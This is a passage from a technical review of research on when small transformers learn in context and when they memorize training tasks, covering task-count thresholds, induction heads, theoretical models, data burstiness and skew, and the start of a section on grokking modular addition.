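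In the pair-memorizing circuit, the first attention layer and the first MLP turn every pair of neighboring symbols into a code, and the second attention layer averages the codes over the whole prompt. This average is a task vector, a list of numbers that identifies the chain. The second MLP combines the task vector with the current symbol to retrieve the stored probabilities.

Gibson and colleagues tested this by running the network on a sequence from one chain and swapping in the task vector from another. The network then predicted with the other chain's probabilities. The swap also worked in networks trained on 64 and 128 chains, but the few connections they had identified were not enough to reproduce those networks' predictions. The circuit in those networks is more complicated than the one described above.

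### The lower threshold is a race

An induction head formed only in networks trained on more than about 94 chains. With fewer chains, the networks memorized first. Adding chains slows memorization but not the formation of the induction head.

The explanation again involves a shrinking training signal. Suppose the network's prediction is a weighted mixture of two circuits' predictions. Each circuit's learning signal is then scaled by its weight, and the weight shifts toward whichever circuit currently predicts better. If one circuit has 90% of the weight, its signal is multiplied by 0.9 and the other's by 0.1. An early lead therefore tends to grow, even if the trailing circuit would eventually have predicted better.

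Gibson and colleagues tested this with two interventions. In one, they made the learning signal ten times weaker for the first layer's attention to the previous symbol, which the induction head needs. They trained for ten times as many steps to compensate, and the threshold roughly doubled. The network's size and how it computed its output stayed the same, so a capacity limit can't explain the change.

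In the other test, they helped the network memorize by giving the second MLP a learned vector that identified the correct chain. The threshold rose about tenfold. This test is less clean, because the extra vectors add weights and perform part of the memorizing circuit's function. As expected, though, the network memorized faster when there were few chains, and the induction head formed at the usual time when there were many.

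Adding chains makes the single-symbol memorizing solution less accurate, because more of the chains have similar symbol frequencies. With enough chains, even a perfect version of this solution has a higher loss than the induction head. The interventions show that speed moves the threshold, but this loss of accuracy may also contribute.

### The upper threshold looks like a capacity limit

Above 94 chains, a network can generalize first and memorize later. Gibson and colleagues expected a second threshold beyond which the network would never memorize. A finite run can't prove that a network will never memorize, and the training loss was still falling slowly at the end of their runs, so they estimated the threshold in two ways.

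They first measured the wait from when the induction head appeared until the training loss fell below that of the generalizing predictor. A loss that low requires some memorizing. The wait rose steeply with the number of chains *K*. A curve proportional to (*K*₂ − *K*)^(−2), plus a linear correction, fitted the data with *K*₂ at about 7,000. Without the correction, the formula gives a wait four times as long at 4,000 chains as at 1,000, and an infinite wait at 7,000.

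They also counted the chains on which the network beat the generalizing predictor. Above about 256 chains, the network memorized only some of them, and the memorized fraction fell roughly in a straight line that would reach zero at about 5,000 chains.

The two estimates agree reasonably well, but both are extrapolations, since the main set of runs stopped at 1,024 chains, far below either figure. A limit in this range is plausible given the size of the network. Each chain has 90 free probabilities, so 7,000 chains have 630,000 free probabilities, while the network has about 91,000 weights by a rough count.

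Gibson and colleagues looked for the bottleneck by building a simplified version of the pair-memorizing circuit and varying its parts. Adding a layer to the MLP that encodes the pairs hardly changed the number of chains at which memorizing stopped helping. Removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers cut this limit by a factor of about ten. The limit also grew roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, up to a length of about 100. The bottleneck therefore seems to be turning the task vector into the right probabilities for thousands of chains, rather than telling the chains apart.

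The same circuit can also generalize. The stripped-down network predicted new chains well without an induction head when it was trained on a very large number of chains and its task vector had at least about 100 numbers, enough to hold a full table of transition probabilities. Finding a task vector in a network therefore doesn't show that the network is recalling a training task.

### How far the two thresholds settle the question

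Gibson and colleagues say their result reconciles Nguyen and Reddy's race with accounts that look more like a capacity limit, such as a theory of linear attention by Lu and others. The reconciliation works to the extent that researchers have used "the threshold" to mean two different things. Nguyen and Reddy measured the number of items at which in-context learning appears, which corresponds to the lower threshold. Raventós and colleagues looked for the number of tasks above which more training moves a network toward the generalizing predictor, which is closer to the upper threshold.

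The training curves in the regression experiment fit this reading. With up to 1,024 tasks, Raventós and colleagues' small transformer came closest to ridge regression partway through training and then moved away. The step at which it came closest grew as about the 0.47 power of the number of tasks, so with 16 times as many tasks it came 3.7 times later. With more tasks than that, the network kept approaching ridge regression until training ended, even in runs of two million steps.

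The regression threshold is less clearly a capacity limit. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* reports that networks past the threshold also keep moving closer to the memorizing predictor, so some of them might switch after much longer training. Raventós and colleagues also did not speed up or slow down one solution independently of the other, the kind of test that identified the race in the Markov chain networks.

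Speed and capacity are also related. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured both in small transformers that learned division modulo a prime number, a form of arithmetic with remainders. They timed how long a network took to generalize, and how long a network of the same size took to memorize random labels containing as much information as the training set. Some networks with ample room to memorize the training set generalized without memorizing it first, so spare capacity alone did not lead to memorizing.

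Capacity did affect the speed of memorizing. Across networks and datasets of different sizes, the time depended mainly on *f*, the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill:

memorizing time ≈ 12.1 × *e*^(11.1*f*) epochs

A network takes about 37 epochs to memorize data that fill 10% of its capacity, and about 3,100 epochs for data that fill 50%. Memorizing can therefore become too slow long before the network runs out of capacity. This would also explain why larger networks, which memorize faster because of their extra capacity, need more tasks before they generalize.

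Comparing the times roughly predicted the network size at which memorization started to happen before generalization. Across ten primes, the predicted and actual sizes had almost the same ranking, but the typical prediction was 48% too high. Memorizing first also had a milder effect than in Nguyen and Reddy's experiment, because the networks that did so still generalized later. Similar timing effects occur in diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) reports that these models take longer to learn more complex rules, while the time they take to memorize stays about the same.

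The direct evidence for a race over the task threshold comes from transformers with one or two layers, on problems where remembering and inferring are easy to tell apart. Nguyen and Reddy point out that larger models may contain many interacting circuits and that natural tasks often don't separate the two so clearly. Large language models contain induction heads, and other researchers have found signs of task vectors in them. But according to Gibson and colleagues, nobody has yet found the circuit that produces those task vectors in a large model, so researchers can't slow it down to see whether the threshold moves.

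## Can the task threshold be predicted from the data alone?

The task threshold can be predicted only partly from the data alone. Several simplified models give formulas, based only on properties of the training data, for when a network starts to handle new tasks, and small transformers follow some of them closely. But how long a network keeps a general method also depends on its size and training. Without constants fitted to trained networks, none of the formulas yields the regression threshold that Raventós and colleagues measured.

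### One task per dimension

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, solved the regression problem for linear attention, a transformer layer without the nonlinear steps. The prompt contains *ℓ* examples (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) of a task *w* with *d* entries. Apart from one minor term, the model's prediction for a new input *x* is

*ŷ* = *x*ᵀ *Γ* (*x*₁*y*₁ + … + *x*<sub>ℓ</sub>*y*<sub>ℓ</sub>)/*ℓ*

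The average on the right points roughly in the direction of *w*, and *Γ*, a *d* × *d* table of trained weights, turns it into a better estimate of *w*. Since *ŷ* is linear in *Γ*, training the model is itself a regression problem with about *d*² unknowns and an exact solution.

The formulas hold in the limit where *d* goes to infinity, the prompt length *ℓ* and the number of training tasks *k* grow in proportion to *d*, and the number of training sequences *n* grows in proportion to *d*². These rates match the *d* numbers the model has to estimate from each prompt and the *d*² weights it has to estimate from the whole training set. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations with *d* around 100 agree with the results.

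Lu and colleagues measure task generalization by a gap, the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. Ridge regression, which ignores the training tasks, has a gap of zero. The memorizing predictor has a large gap, and closing it takes a number of tasks that is exponential in *d*. For linear attention with very long prompts and very many training sequences, the gap is

(1 − *k*/*d*)(1 + *cρ*/(1 + *ρ*)) if *k* < *d*, and 0 if *k* > *d*

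where *ρ* is the noise variance and *c* is the ratio *n*/(*dℓ*), which stays fixed in this limit. Without noise, the gap is just 1 − *k*/*d*. In 100 dimensions, it is 0.5 with 50 tasks, 0.1 with 90 and zero with 100. The gap comes from directions outside the span of the training tasks. With 50 tasks, these directions hold on average half of a new task's squared length.

Even in this limit, the gap shrinks steadily to zero and then stays there, so the transition is a kink rather than a jump. With prompts of realistic length, the gap falls smoothly, without a kink, and once there are many tasks, doubling their number halves the gap.

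### Why trained transformers need far more tasks

In 8 dimensions, the theoretical threshold of *k* = *d* is 8 tasks, but the main network of Raventós and colleagues needed at least 16,384, about 2,000 times as many. The theory does seem to get the dependence on dimension right, since the measured threshold also grew in proportion to dimension.

The difference arises mainly because linear attention cannot express the memorizing predictor, as Turnbull and Simon (2026) point out in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*. The formula for *ŷ* above cannot produce that predictor's exponential weights. The condition *k* = *d* therefore describes when the training tasks cover every direction. A full transformer can still memorize tasks that cover every direction, and the regression threshold describes when it stops doing so.

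Lu and colleagues also trained ordinary nonlinear transformers in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions, and the gap came close to zero at slightly fewer than *d* tasks. This seems to support the theory beyond linear attention, but the networks were small, with layers only *d* + 1 wide, and had 10*d*² training sequences (64,000 in 80 dimensions) instead of 128 million. The criterion also differed, since it was a small gap rather than a reversal in the effect of extra training. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters most.

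### Tasks that favor some directions

So far, tasks have varied equally in every direction. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, drop this assumption. They describe the tasks by two covariance matrices, *C*<sub>train</sub> and *C*<sub>test</sub>, which record how much training and test tasks vary in each direction. The test error then has a component that measures the mismatch between the two. A simplified version of this component is

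trace(*C*<sub>test</sub> *C*<sub>train</sub>⁻¹)/*d*

For diagonal matrices, the mismatch is the test variance divided by the training variance, averaged over directions. Suppose there are two directions, with training variances of 1.8 and 0.2. If the test tasks vary only in the first direction, with variance 2, the mismatch is (2/1.8)/2 = 0.56. If they vary only in the second, with the same variance, it is (2/0.2)/2 = 5. The full formula also depends on the number of tasks, the prompt length and the noise.

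In this model, adding training tasks can make performance worse. In simulations with 120 dimensions, more tasks lowered the error when the test tasks came from the training distribution. When the test tasks lay in poorly aligned directions, the error could rise with the number of tasks, or fall and then rise. Whether adding tasks helps or hurts can therefore depend on the choice of test tasks, which the number of training tasks doesn't capture. The full mismatch measure also predicted the errors of nonlinear transformers.

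There is also a guarantee on how many tasks are enough. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, study a similar linear model that trains on each task once. They prove that its error exceeds the best the model can achieve by at most a quickly vanishing term plus a multiple of

effective dimension / (*k* / log *k*)

The effective dimension is at most *d*², and much smaller if the inputs vary mainly in a few directions. In the worst case, the bound shrinks roughly as *d*²/*k*. This suggests that far more tasks are needed than *k* = *d*, but each task here has only one sequence, and Lu and colleagues also need about *d*² sequences. The bound does not give a threshold, because it falls smoothly and does not show that learning fails below any particular *k*.

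### Trading loss against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* includes the memorizing predictor that linear attention lacks. It models a transformer's output as a weighted average of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. The weight on the memorizing predictor is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*η*)), with

*η* = *γ* *t*^(1−*α*) Δ*L* − Δ*C*

Δ*C* = ln 2 × (*C*<sub>mem</sub>^*β* − *C*<sub>gen</sub>^*β*)

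Here *t* is the number of training steps, and Δ*L* is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks. *C*<sub>mem</sub> and *C*<sub>gen</sub> are the complexities of the two predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data each one needs. In Bayesian terms, *η* is the log posterior odds of memorizing, which equal the evidence for it from training minus a prior penalty for its complexity.

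The three remaining constants come from fitting the formula to trained transformers. *α* sets how much the accumulation of evidence slows during training, *β* sets how strongly complexity counts, and *γ* sets the scale of the evidence.

The task threshold arises because each added task raises Δ*C* and lowers Δ*L*. Δ*L* falls because a longer list of tasks resembles the full distribution more closely. With the amount of training fixed, *η* eventually drops below zero. If the evidence term is 10 and the penalty is 8, *η* is 2 and the memorizing predictor has 88% of the weight. If the penalty is 12 instead, *η* is −2 and the memorizing predictor has 12%. The weight changes quickly but continuously.

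Setting *η* to zero also gives the step at which a network switches from generalizing to memorizing:

*t** = (Δ*C* / (*γ* Δ*L*))^(1/(1−*α*))

If *α* were 0.5, doubling the ratio of penalty to loss advantage would make the switch take four times as long to occur. As Δ*L* approaches zero, *t** goes to infinity.

The researchers tested the formula on linear regression, classification of labeled items, and an urn problem in which a transformer sees colored balls from one of many urns and predicts the next color. They fitted the three constants on some combinations of task number and training time, then predicted the rest. Across 72 maps with different network widths, prompt lengths and dimensions, the formula explained on average 97% of the variance in the transformers' regression outputs. It matched 92% of their classifications, and in the urn problem the rank correlation was 0.97.

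This is the broadest fit of any theory here, but it does not predict the threshold from the data alone. Its constants have to be obtained by training transformers on the problem, and they depend on the network. Widening the MLP lowered *β*, which weakened the complexity penalty and increased memorizing. The researchers acknowledge that compressed file size is a rough measure of how difficult a predictor is for a transformer to implement. The learning rate also decreased during training, which made the last observed switches happen later than predicted.

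### Counting parameters in a topic model

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, study the urn problem under another name and derive its transitions without fitted constants. The urns are topics and the balls are words. Four numbers describe the data:

- *K* is the number of words in the vocabulary.
- *D* is the number of topics. Each topic is a random set of probabilities for the *K* words.
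- *T* is the number of words in a document. All of them come independently from one topic.
- *N* is the number of training documents.

The memorizing predictor works out which of the *D* topics a document has and uses that topic's probabilities. Cagnetta and Christensen prefer to call it specialized, because it stores the topics and not the training documents. The generalizing predictor just counts. After *s* words, of which *c* were the word *a*, it gives *a* a probability of

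(*c* + 1)/(*s* + *K*)

With 32 words in the vocabulary and 10 words read, a word that has occurred four times gets a probability of 5/42, or 12%, and a word that has not occurred gets 1/42, or 2.4%.

To specialize, a learner has to estimate *D*(*K* − 1) free probabilities from *NT* words. Cagnetta and Christensen prove that when *N* is large, the best possible learner's average loss per word exceeds that of the specialized predictor by

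*D*(*K* − 1)/(2*NT*) ≈ *DK*/(2*NT*)

The counting rule is cheaper to learn. It belongs to a family of linear maps from *K* counts to *K* probabilities, with about *K*² adjustable numbers, so the corresponding excess is *K*²/(2*NT*). The rule becomes worth using once this excess is smaller than *G*, the average amount by which counting beats a uniform guess. This gives two scales for the number of documents:

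*N*<sub>ICL</sub> = *K*²/(2*TG*), where the counting rule appears

*N*<sub>spec</sub> = *DK*/*T*, where specialization sets in

Only *N*<sub>spec</sub> depends on the number of topics. The counting rule therefore appears before specialization if *D* is well above *K*/(2*G*).

For *K* = 32, *D* = 512 and *T* = 128, the excess loss is about 64/*N* nats per word for specializing and 4/*N* for the counting rule (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). *G* is about 0.23 nats. The counting rule should appear at about 17 documents, and specializing should replace it at about 128. With the same *K* and *T*, these two document counts coincide at about 69 topics.

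| Topics *D* | Counting rule appears (documents) | Specialization sets in (documents) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 17 | 8 |
| 69 | 17 | 17 |
| 512 | 17 | 128 |
| 4,096 | 17 | 1,024 |

With 32 topics, specialization sets in first, so there is no period with the counting rule alone. These switching points are only order-of-magnitude estimates. At 128 documents, the formula 64/*N* gives an excess of 0.5 nats, more than the 0.41 nats that separate a uniform guess from perfect knowledge of the topic. The formula becomes accurate only with more data, such as at 1,280 documents, where it gives 0.05 nats.

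Results for one-layer transformers matched both scales. Cagnetta and Christensen varied *K*, *D* and *T* and plotted the loss on training topics against *NT*/(*DK*), the number of training words per parameter. The curves coincided and approached their floor at the predicted rate. The number of documents at which the loss on new topics began to fall did not depend on *D*, and this loss rose again at around *N*<sub>spec</sub>.

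The agreement is impressive, but the experiment was designed to remove most of the network's influence. For every combination of *K*, *D*, *T* and *N*, the researchers chose the best network width, batch size, learning rate and training length, and for the main curves they kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on fresh documents from the training topics. The result therefore shows what a well-tuned network can learn from the data, and a network of fixed size might behave differently. The estimate for the counting rule also assumes that a transformer learns the rule about as efficiently as a direct fit of *K*² numbers, which the researchers support by experiment but do not prove.

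Counting parameters in the same way suggests that a shortage of data did not cause the regression threshold. With 32,768 tasks of eight numbers each, the transformer had 262,144 numbers to learn. The 128 million training sequences contained about two billion input-output pairs, or nearly 8,000 for each number. If anything like the topic-model formula holds for regression, the transformer had more than enough data to specialize, yet it stayed close to ridge regression. That leaves the limits of the network and its training as the cause, as in the explanations based on speed and capacity. Cagnetta and Christensen similarly conclude from their model that, as the corpus grows, a network will specialize unless a constraint on its parameters or training budget prevents it.

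### Smooth crossovers in the solvable models

Turnbull and Simon question whether the number of tasks is the right quantity. They analyze the regression problem for kernel machines, which combine fixed features of the input instead of learning their own. One can write the memorizing predictor as a sum of polynomial terms, and a kernel machine learns the low-degree terms first. As the number of training sequences grows, it first learns the average training task, then comes close to ridge regression once it has the terms up to degree three, and finally adds the higher-degree terms that pull its predictions toward individual training tasks. On this account, the general method is a partly learned version of the memorizing predictor. The machine learns the terms gradually, and its error on new tasks falls and then rises without a jump.

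A general solution can rise and fall without a race between circuits, because this happens even in a kernel machine, which has no circuits that form during training. There is still evidence for a race in small transformers, where changing how fast one solution formed moved the threshold.

The low-degree terms depend on the mean and covariance of the training tasks, and the higher-degree terms depend on finer statistics, which vanish if the tasks are exactly Gaussian. Turnbull and Simon conclude that what matters is how Gaussian the set of tasks is. Adding random tasks helps because a larger sample resembles a Gaussian more closely. They tested this on transformers by removing higher-order statistics from the training tasks while keeping the number of tasks fixed. Memorization came substantially later, which a theory based only on the number of tasks cannot explain.

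Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solve the training of linear attention at finite size, with a new task in every prompt. In 10 dimensions, a model trained on 10 prompts fitted them almost perfectly while its error on new tasks rose. With 100 prompts, the error on new tasks fell throughout training. As the number of prompts increased between these two cases, the relative difference between test and training error dropped steeply. Bai and Huang stress that this drop is not a strict phase transition, which exists only in infinite systems, and they call their dividing line between the two cases a rough estimate.

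The choice of axis can also turn a smooth crossover into a step. Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, extend the theory to tasks that apply a nonlinear function to *w*·*x*. In the special case of a linear function, with unlimited tasks and training sequences and no noise, their formula for the error reduces to

1/(1 + *ℓ*/*d*)

Lowering the error from 0.9 to 0.1 requires prompts 81 times as long, whatever the dimension *d*. If we write the prompt length as *ℓ* = *d*^*s* and plot the error against *s*, this drop spans 1.6 units of *s* when *d* is 16 but only 0.3 units when *d* is a million. In the limit of infinite *d*, it becomes a jump at *s* = 1.

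Gu and colleagues also show that error can depend strongly on the architecture when the data stay the same. They compared a model that applies fixed nonlinear features before attention with one that applies a trained nonlinear function afterward. With 24 training tasks in 32 dimensions and unlimited training sequences, the predicted error on training tasks is 0.02 for fixed features and 0.04 for the trained function. On new tasks, the predicted error is 0.67 for fixed features and 0.36 for the trained function.

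### Where the theories disagree

| Theory | Main assumption | Constants fitted to networks | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | The model is linear attention, which cannot memorize as a transformer can | None | The gap between new and training tasks closes at *k* = *d* |
| *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* | Outputs mix two predictors, with a penalty for complexity | Three | The threshold moves with training time and network width |
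| Cagnetta and Christensen | The network uses its data about as well as possible | None | With enough topics, the general method comes first and lasts until *N* is around *DK*/*T* |
| Turnbull and Simon | The model learns polynomial terms in order of degree | None | Memorizing depends on the finer statistics of the task set |

The theories differ most clearly on what happens with unlimited data and training. Linear attention keeps its general method because it cannot memorize. The other three theories predict that a network with enough capacity eventually memorizes or specializes for any finite number of tasks. Raventós and colleagues extrapolated the opposite from their transformers.

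Changing the finer statistics of the tasks while keeping their number fixed could distinguish between the remaining theories. Under the complexity formula, such a change can delay memorizing only if it makes the memorizing predictor harder to compress or reduces its advantage on the training tasks. Both effects can be measured before any network is trained.

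## How do clustering and skew in the data affect learning from the prompt?

Clustering in the training data and a large number of rare items both push a transformer toward learning from its prompt. Skew, where a few items are common and most are rare, lets it also memorize the common ones. In small experiments these effects are mostly gradual. In text, there is something closer to a threshold in how reliably word pairs repeat, but it applies to copying from the prompt, which is only one kind of in-context learning.

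Two short sequences illustrate burstiness. Each letter stands for a kind of image. The network sees eight images with their labels and must then label a ninth.

- A B A C B A D B, then A
- E K B R M F T J, then A

The first sequence is bursty. It shows the label of A three times, so the network can copy it. In the second, the network has to rely on a label it remembers. A dataset can contain more bursty sequences without any image becoming more common overall.

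### Clustering, rarity and changing meanings

Chan and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on sequences like these, using 1,623 handwritten characters, each drawn by 20 people. Each character normally kept the same label in training, so the network could get a bursty sequence right either by remembering the label or by copying it from the sequence. A second character also appeared three times, so the network couldn't succeed by picking the most common label. Guessing scores 50% on their test of in-context learning and about 0.06% on their test of in-weights learning.

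Raising the share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. With that share fixed at 90%, three other changes also favored in-context learning.

- **More characters.** In-context learning improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, a number they reached by rotating and mirroring the images. Rarity doesn't fully explain the weaker memorizing. Even after equally many exposures to each character, the network with 1,600 of them had memorized less.
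- **Several labels per character.** The label varied between sequences but stayed the same within one, much as an ambiguous word tends to keep one meaning within a document. A remembered label is then often wrong, while the prompt is still right.
- **Variation within a character.** Chan and colleagues went from one fixed image per character, through noisy copies of it, to all 20 drawings. To their surprise, making characters harder to recognize tended to help in-context learning, because it hurt memorizing more. There is a limit to this, since a network that can't match two drawings of a character can't use the prompt either.

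Chan and colleagues describe all of these as trends and report no threshold, but they averaged over three or five seeds per setting, which could hide a split between runs. Architecture also mattered, as recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one element at a time, never beat guessing on the in-context test with the same kind of data.

### Why a skewed distribution keeps both kinds of learning

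In a Zipfian distribution, the frequency of the *r*-th most common item is proportional to 1/*r*^*α*. When the exponent *α* is 1, the second item is half as common as the first and the tenth is a tenth as common. The table applies the formula to 12,800 characters, the number Chan and colleagues used to test skew.

| Exponent *α* | Share of the most common character | Share of the top 10 | Share of all characters below rank 1,000 |
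|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008% | 0.08% | 92% |
| 1 | 10% | 29% | 25% |
| 2 | 61% | 94% | 0.06% |

With no skew, the network learned from the prompt and memorized nothing. With strong skew, it memorized the common characters and lost in-context learning. It did well on both at an exponent of 1, which is about the exponent for word frequencies in many languages. The table suggests this is because a few characters are then common enough to memorize, but a quarter of the data still consists of characters that each appear very rarely. The network did not memorize the rare characters at any exponent.

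The in-context result at exponent 1 counted only the network's preference between the two labels in the prompt. When Chan and colleagues let the network choose among all labels, its accuracy was still above chance, but it often gave a label that was not in the prompt. A network can evidently have both abilities and not reliably use the right one. They also warn that the best exponent may differ under other training conditions.

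Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, calculate how much pressure rare items maintain. Their simplified transformer has to complete a pair after seeing that pair earlier in the prompt. Common items have a usual partner, which the network can memorize ("Alan" is often followed by "Turing"). Rare items never recur across sequences. Once the network has memorized the usual partners, the training signal for in-context learning shrinks to a fraction

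*f*ᵣ + (1 − *f*ᵣ)*f*ᵥ

of its original strength, where *f*ᵣ is the share of rare items and *f*ᵥ is how often a common item has an unusual partner. If 10% of items are rare and common items have an unusual partner 5% of the time, 14.5% of the signal remains. If both shares are zero, none remains. Burstiness works on the other side, by strengthening the signal: if the relevant pair occurs *b* times in a long prompt, the signal is about *b* times as strong.

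These formulas vary smoothly with the data, so they contain no threshold. A small change in the signal can still determine whether the network first learns to memorize or to learn in context.

### A two-layer network with the same behavior

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced the main findings with a much smaller network. It has two attention layers with one attention unit (head) each, followed by a classifier. Instead of images, the network receives random points scattered around class centers. Each prompt contains eight labeled points, and there are 32 possible labels.

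In-context learning came from an induction head, the circuit that finds an earlier copy of the current item and reads off what followed it. Reddy replaced the attention layers with a model of an induction head that had only two adjustable numbers, and this simpler model responded to the data in the same ways. He again proposes that memorizing and in-context learning race each other. Memorizing is slower when there are more classes and more variation within them, while extra copies of the relevant item speed up in-context learning. With a Zipf exponent of 1, the network memorizes common classes quickly, but the rare ones keep the loss up until the induction head forms. After that the loss is near zero everywhere and memorizing stops, which would explain why the network never memorizes the rare classes.

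Reddy's network always ended up memorizing if any of the sequences were non-bursty, whereas Chan and colleagues found in-context learning with 10% non-bursty sequences. Reddy points out that a network can't solve the non-bursty sequences from the prompt alone, so only memorizing can bring the loss to zero. Chan and colleagues' larger network may have been further from that end point, since some of their networks also moved toward memorizing later in training.

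What was abrupt in Reddy's experiments was the change during training. His simplified formula for the attention on the correct label shows why:

share = *e*^*y* / (*e*^*y* + 2*N*), with *y* = *m* *e*^*p* / (*e*^*p* + *N*)

*N* is the number of labeled items, *p* is how strongly the first layer attends to the preceding element, and *m* is how strongly the second layer attends to a match. With *N* = 8, the share starts at 6%. Raising *p* to 5 alone leaves it at 6%, and raising *m* to 10 alone lifts it to 16%. Raising both brings it to 99.9%. Each change has little effect without the other, so learning is slow until both are partly in place.

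An easier partial solution helps the network through this slow stage. The network first learns to guess among the eight labels in the prompt, which raises accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Reddy removed this step by putting every possible label in every prompt exactly once, and the network then learned the in-context solution with only two of six random seeds.

### Is rarity itself what matters?

A common item can also be hard to memorize, for example if its appearance varies a lot. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, a separate group led by Bryan Chan, argue that what counts is how learnable an item is, and that frequency matters because it affects this. In their model, a switch chooses for each input whichever of the two predictors has the lower expected error. With *C* possible labels and *n* examples of an item, the extra loss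 from relying on memory is approximately

((*C* − 1)/2) × ln(*n*)/*n*

With 10 labels, that is 0.21 after 100 examples and 0.03 after 1,000. The loss from relying on the prompt depends instead on how many irrelevant examples the prompt contains. If that loss were 0.1 above the minimum, memory would become better than the prompt after about 250 examples. Common items reach that point sooner than rare ones, so average accuracy can change gradually even if the switch is sharp for every item.

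To test this, Chan, Chen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on five common and five rare classes, with the number of training steps fixed and the training set growing from 64 to about a million examples. As the set grew, the transformers stopped using the prompt, first for the common classes and later for the rare ones. At intermediate sizes, they used memory for the common classes and the prompt for the rare ones. When the researchers doubled the noise in the inputs without changing the class frequencies, the transformers kept using the prompt even with the largest training set, which supports the argument about learnability.

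They also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight statements about where people live. When the prompt gave a different city, the original model always answered with that city, but the fine-tuned model sometimes answered with the memorized one. Eight facts are very little evidence, but the effect is in the same direction as in the small experiments.

### Repetition in text

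Language has no separate images and labels, so *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) splits burstiness into two measurable quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens (words or parts of words) that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A and the second E are followed by the same tokens as before, but the second B is not, and the last F has no token after it, so the reliability is 2 out of 4, or 0.5.

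They generated text from the word-pair statistics of web pages, imposed 60 combinations of the two quantities, and trained a two-layer language model on each. They scored each model by its best induction head, from 0 to 1, according to how much attention the head paid to the right token. The combinations with and without strong induction heads fell on two sides of a boundary, where the fitted score is one half:

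reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

At a frequency of 0.1, the fitted score rises from 0.03 at a reliability of 0.2 to 0.83 at 0.5, with the boundary at 0.37. The score rises much less steeply with frequency. Going from half to twice the boundary value raises it from 0.02 to 0.98 for reliability, but only from 0.20 to 0.80 for frequency. With only one model per combination, the experiment can't show whether runs near the boundary split into two groups.

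Aoyama and colleagues found a similar pattern in real text when they selected passages by whether they contained a repeated word pair. No induction heads formed when 30% of the passages had one, and the heads became gradually stronger as the share increased further. These results support the earlier findings on burstiness. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) also finds that burstier training sequences are associated with better in-context learning, but suggests that the cause may be fewer distractions within each sequence. Zucchet, D'Angelo and Lampinen (2025) report in *The emergence of sparse attention* that repetition can also greatly speed up the formation of attention patterns such as induction heads.

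Skew mattered less in text-like data. Aoyama and colleagues built artificial languages with uniform, bell-shaped and Zipfian word frequencies. The shape of the distribution made no difference when repetition was very high or very low. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only in a Zipfian language whose words also fell into categories. These findings are compatible with the result on handwritten characters, where the special benefit of skew was that the network kept both kinds of learning, because Aoyama and colleagues measured only induction heads.

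### Copying and other uses of the prompt

An induction head copies, but language models also use prompts in ways that copying can't explain, such as answering "Cairo" for Egypt after seeing other countries with their capitals. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether this ability also depends on repetition in the training text. They trained a billion-parameter model on ordinary text, excluding from the loss every token that completed a word pair already present in the passage (31.7% of all tokens). The model still received these tokens as input, but it wasn't trained to predict them.

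After 5,000 steps, the model was much worse at copying than a normal model. It continued a repeated random sequence correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7%. A model with equally many tokens removed at random scored 93.5%, so a general loss of training signal did not cause the drop. But on 34 tasks that require more than copying, the model's final accuracy was 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model. When Şahin and colleagues made sure that the answer did not appear among the examples in the prompt, the model with less copying did better, at 22.1% against 15.1%. The main comparison used one seed per model.

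Natural repetition also seems to be poor training for combining several facts from a prompt. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave language models invented word endings, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. A prompt might show that "big one zud" is "zud-or-um" and ask for "big many wug". Copying the nearest example gives "wug-or-um", while applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak". Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied form and eight the correct one. Yang and colleagues then trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on a further billion tokens that included natural passages in which a term is defined and used again later. The model still followed the nearest example, but training on synthetic documents that defined endings and then asked for them shifted it to the correct form.

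## How large must a training set be for grokking to occur?

Small transformers usually need between 15% and 30% of all possible examples to grok modular addition, the task in most experiments on grokking. But Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, trained one network that generalized from only 12% of the examples, after 18 million epochs. How much data a network needs depends on how long it trains, settings such as weight decay, and how many numbers the task involves.

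### Filling in an addition table

In modular addition, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number *p*. With *p* = 113, 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. Both inputs run from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Experimenters train the network on a random fraction of these pairs, such as 30% (3,831 pairs), and test it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it cannot use the digits and must learn the structure of addition from the training examples alone.

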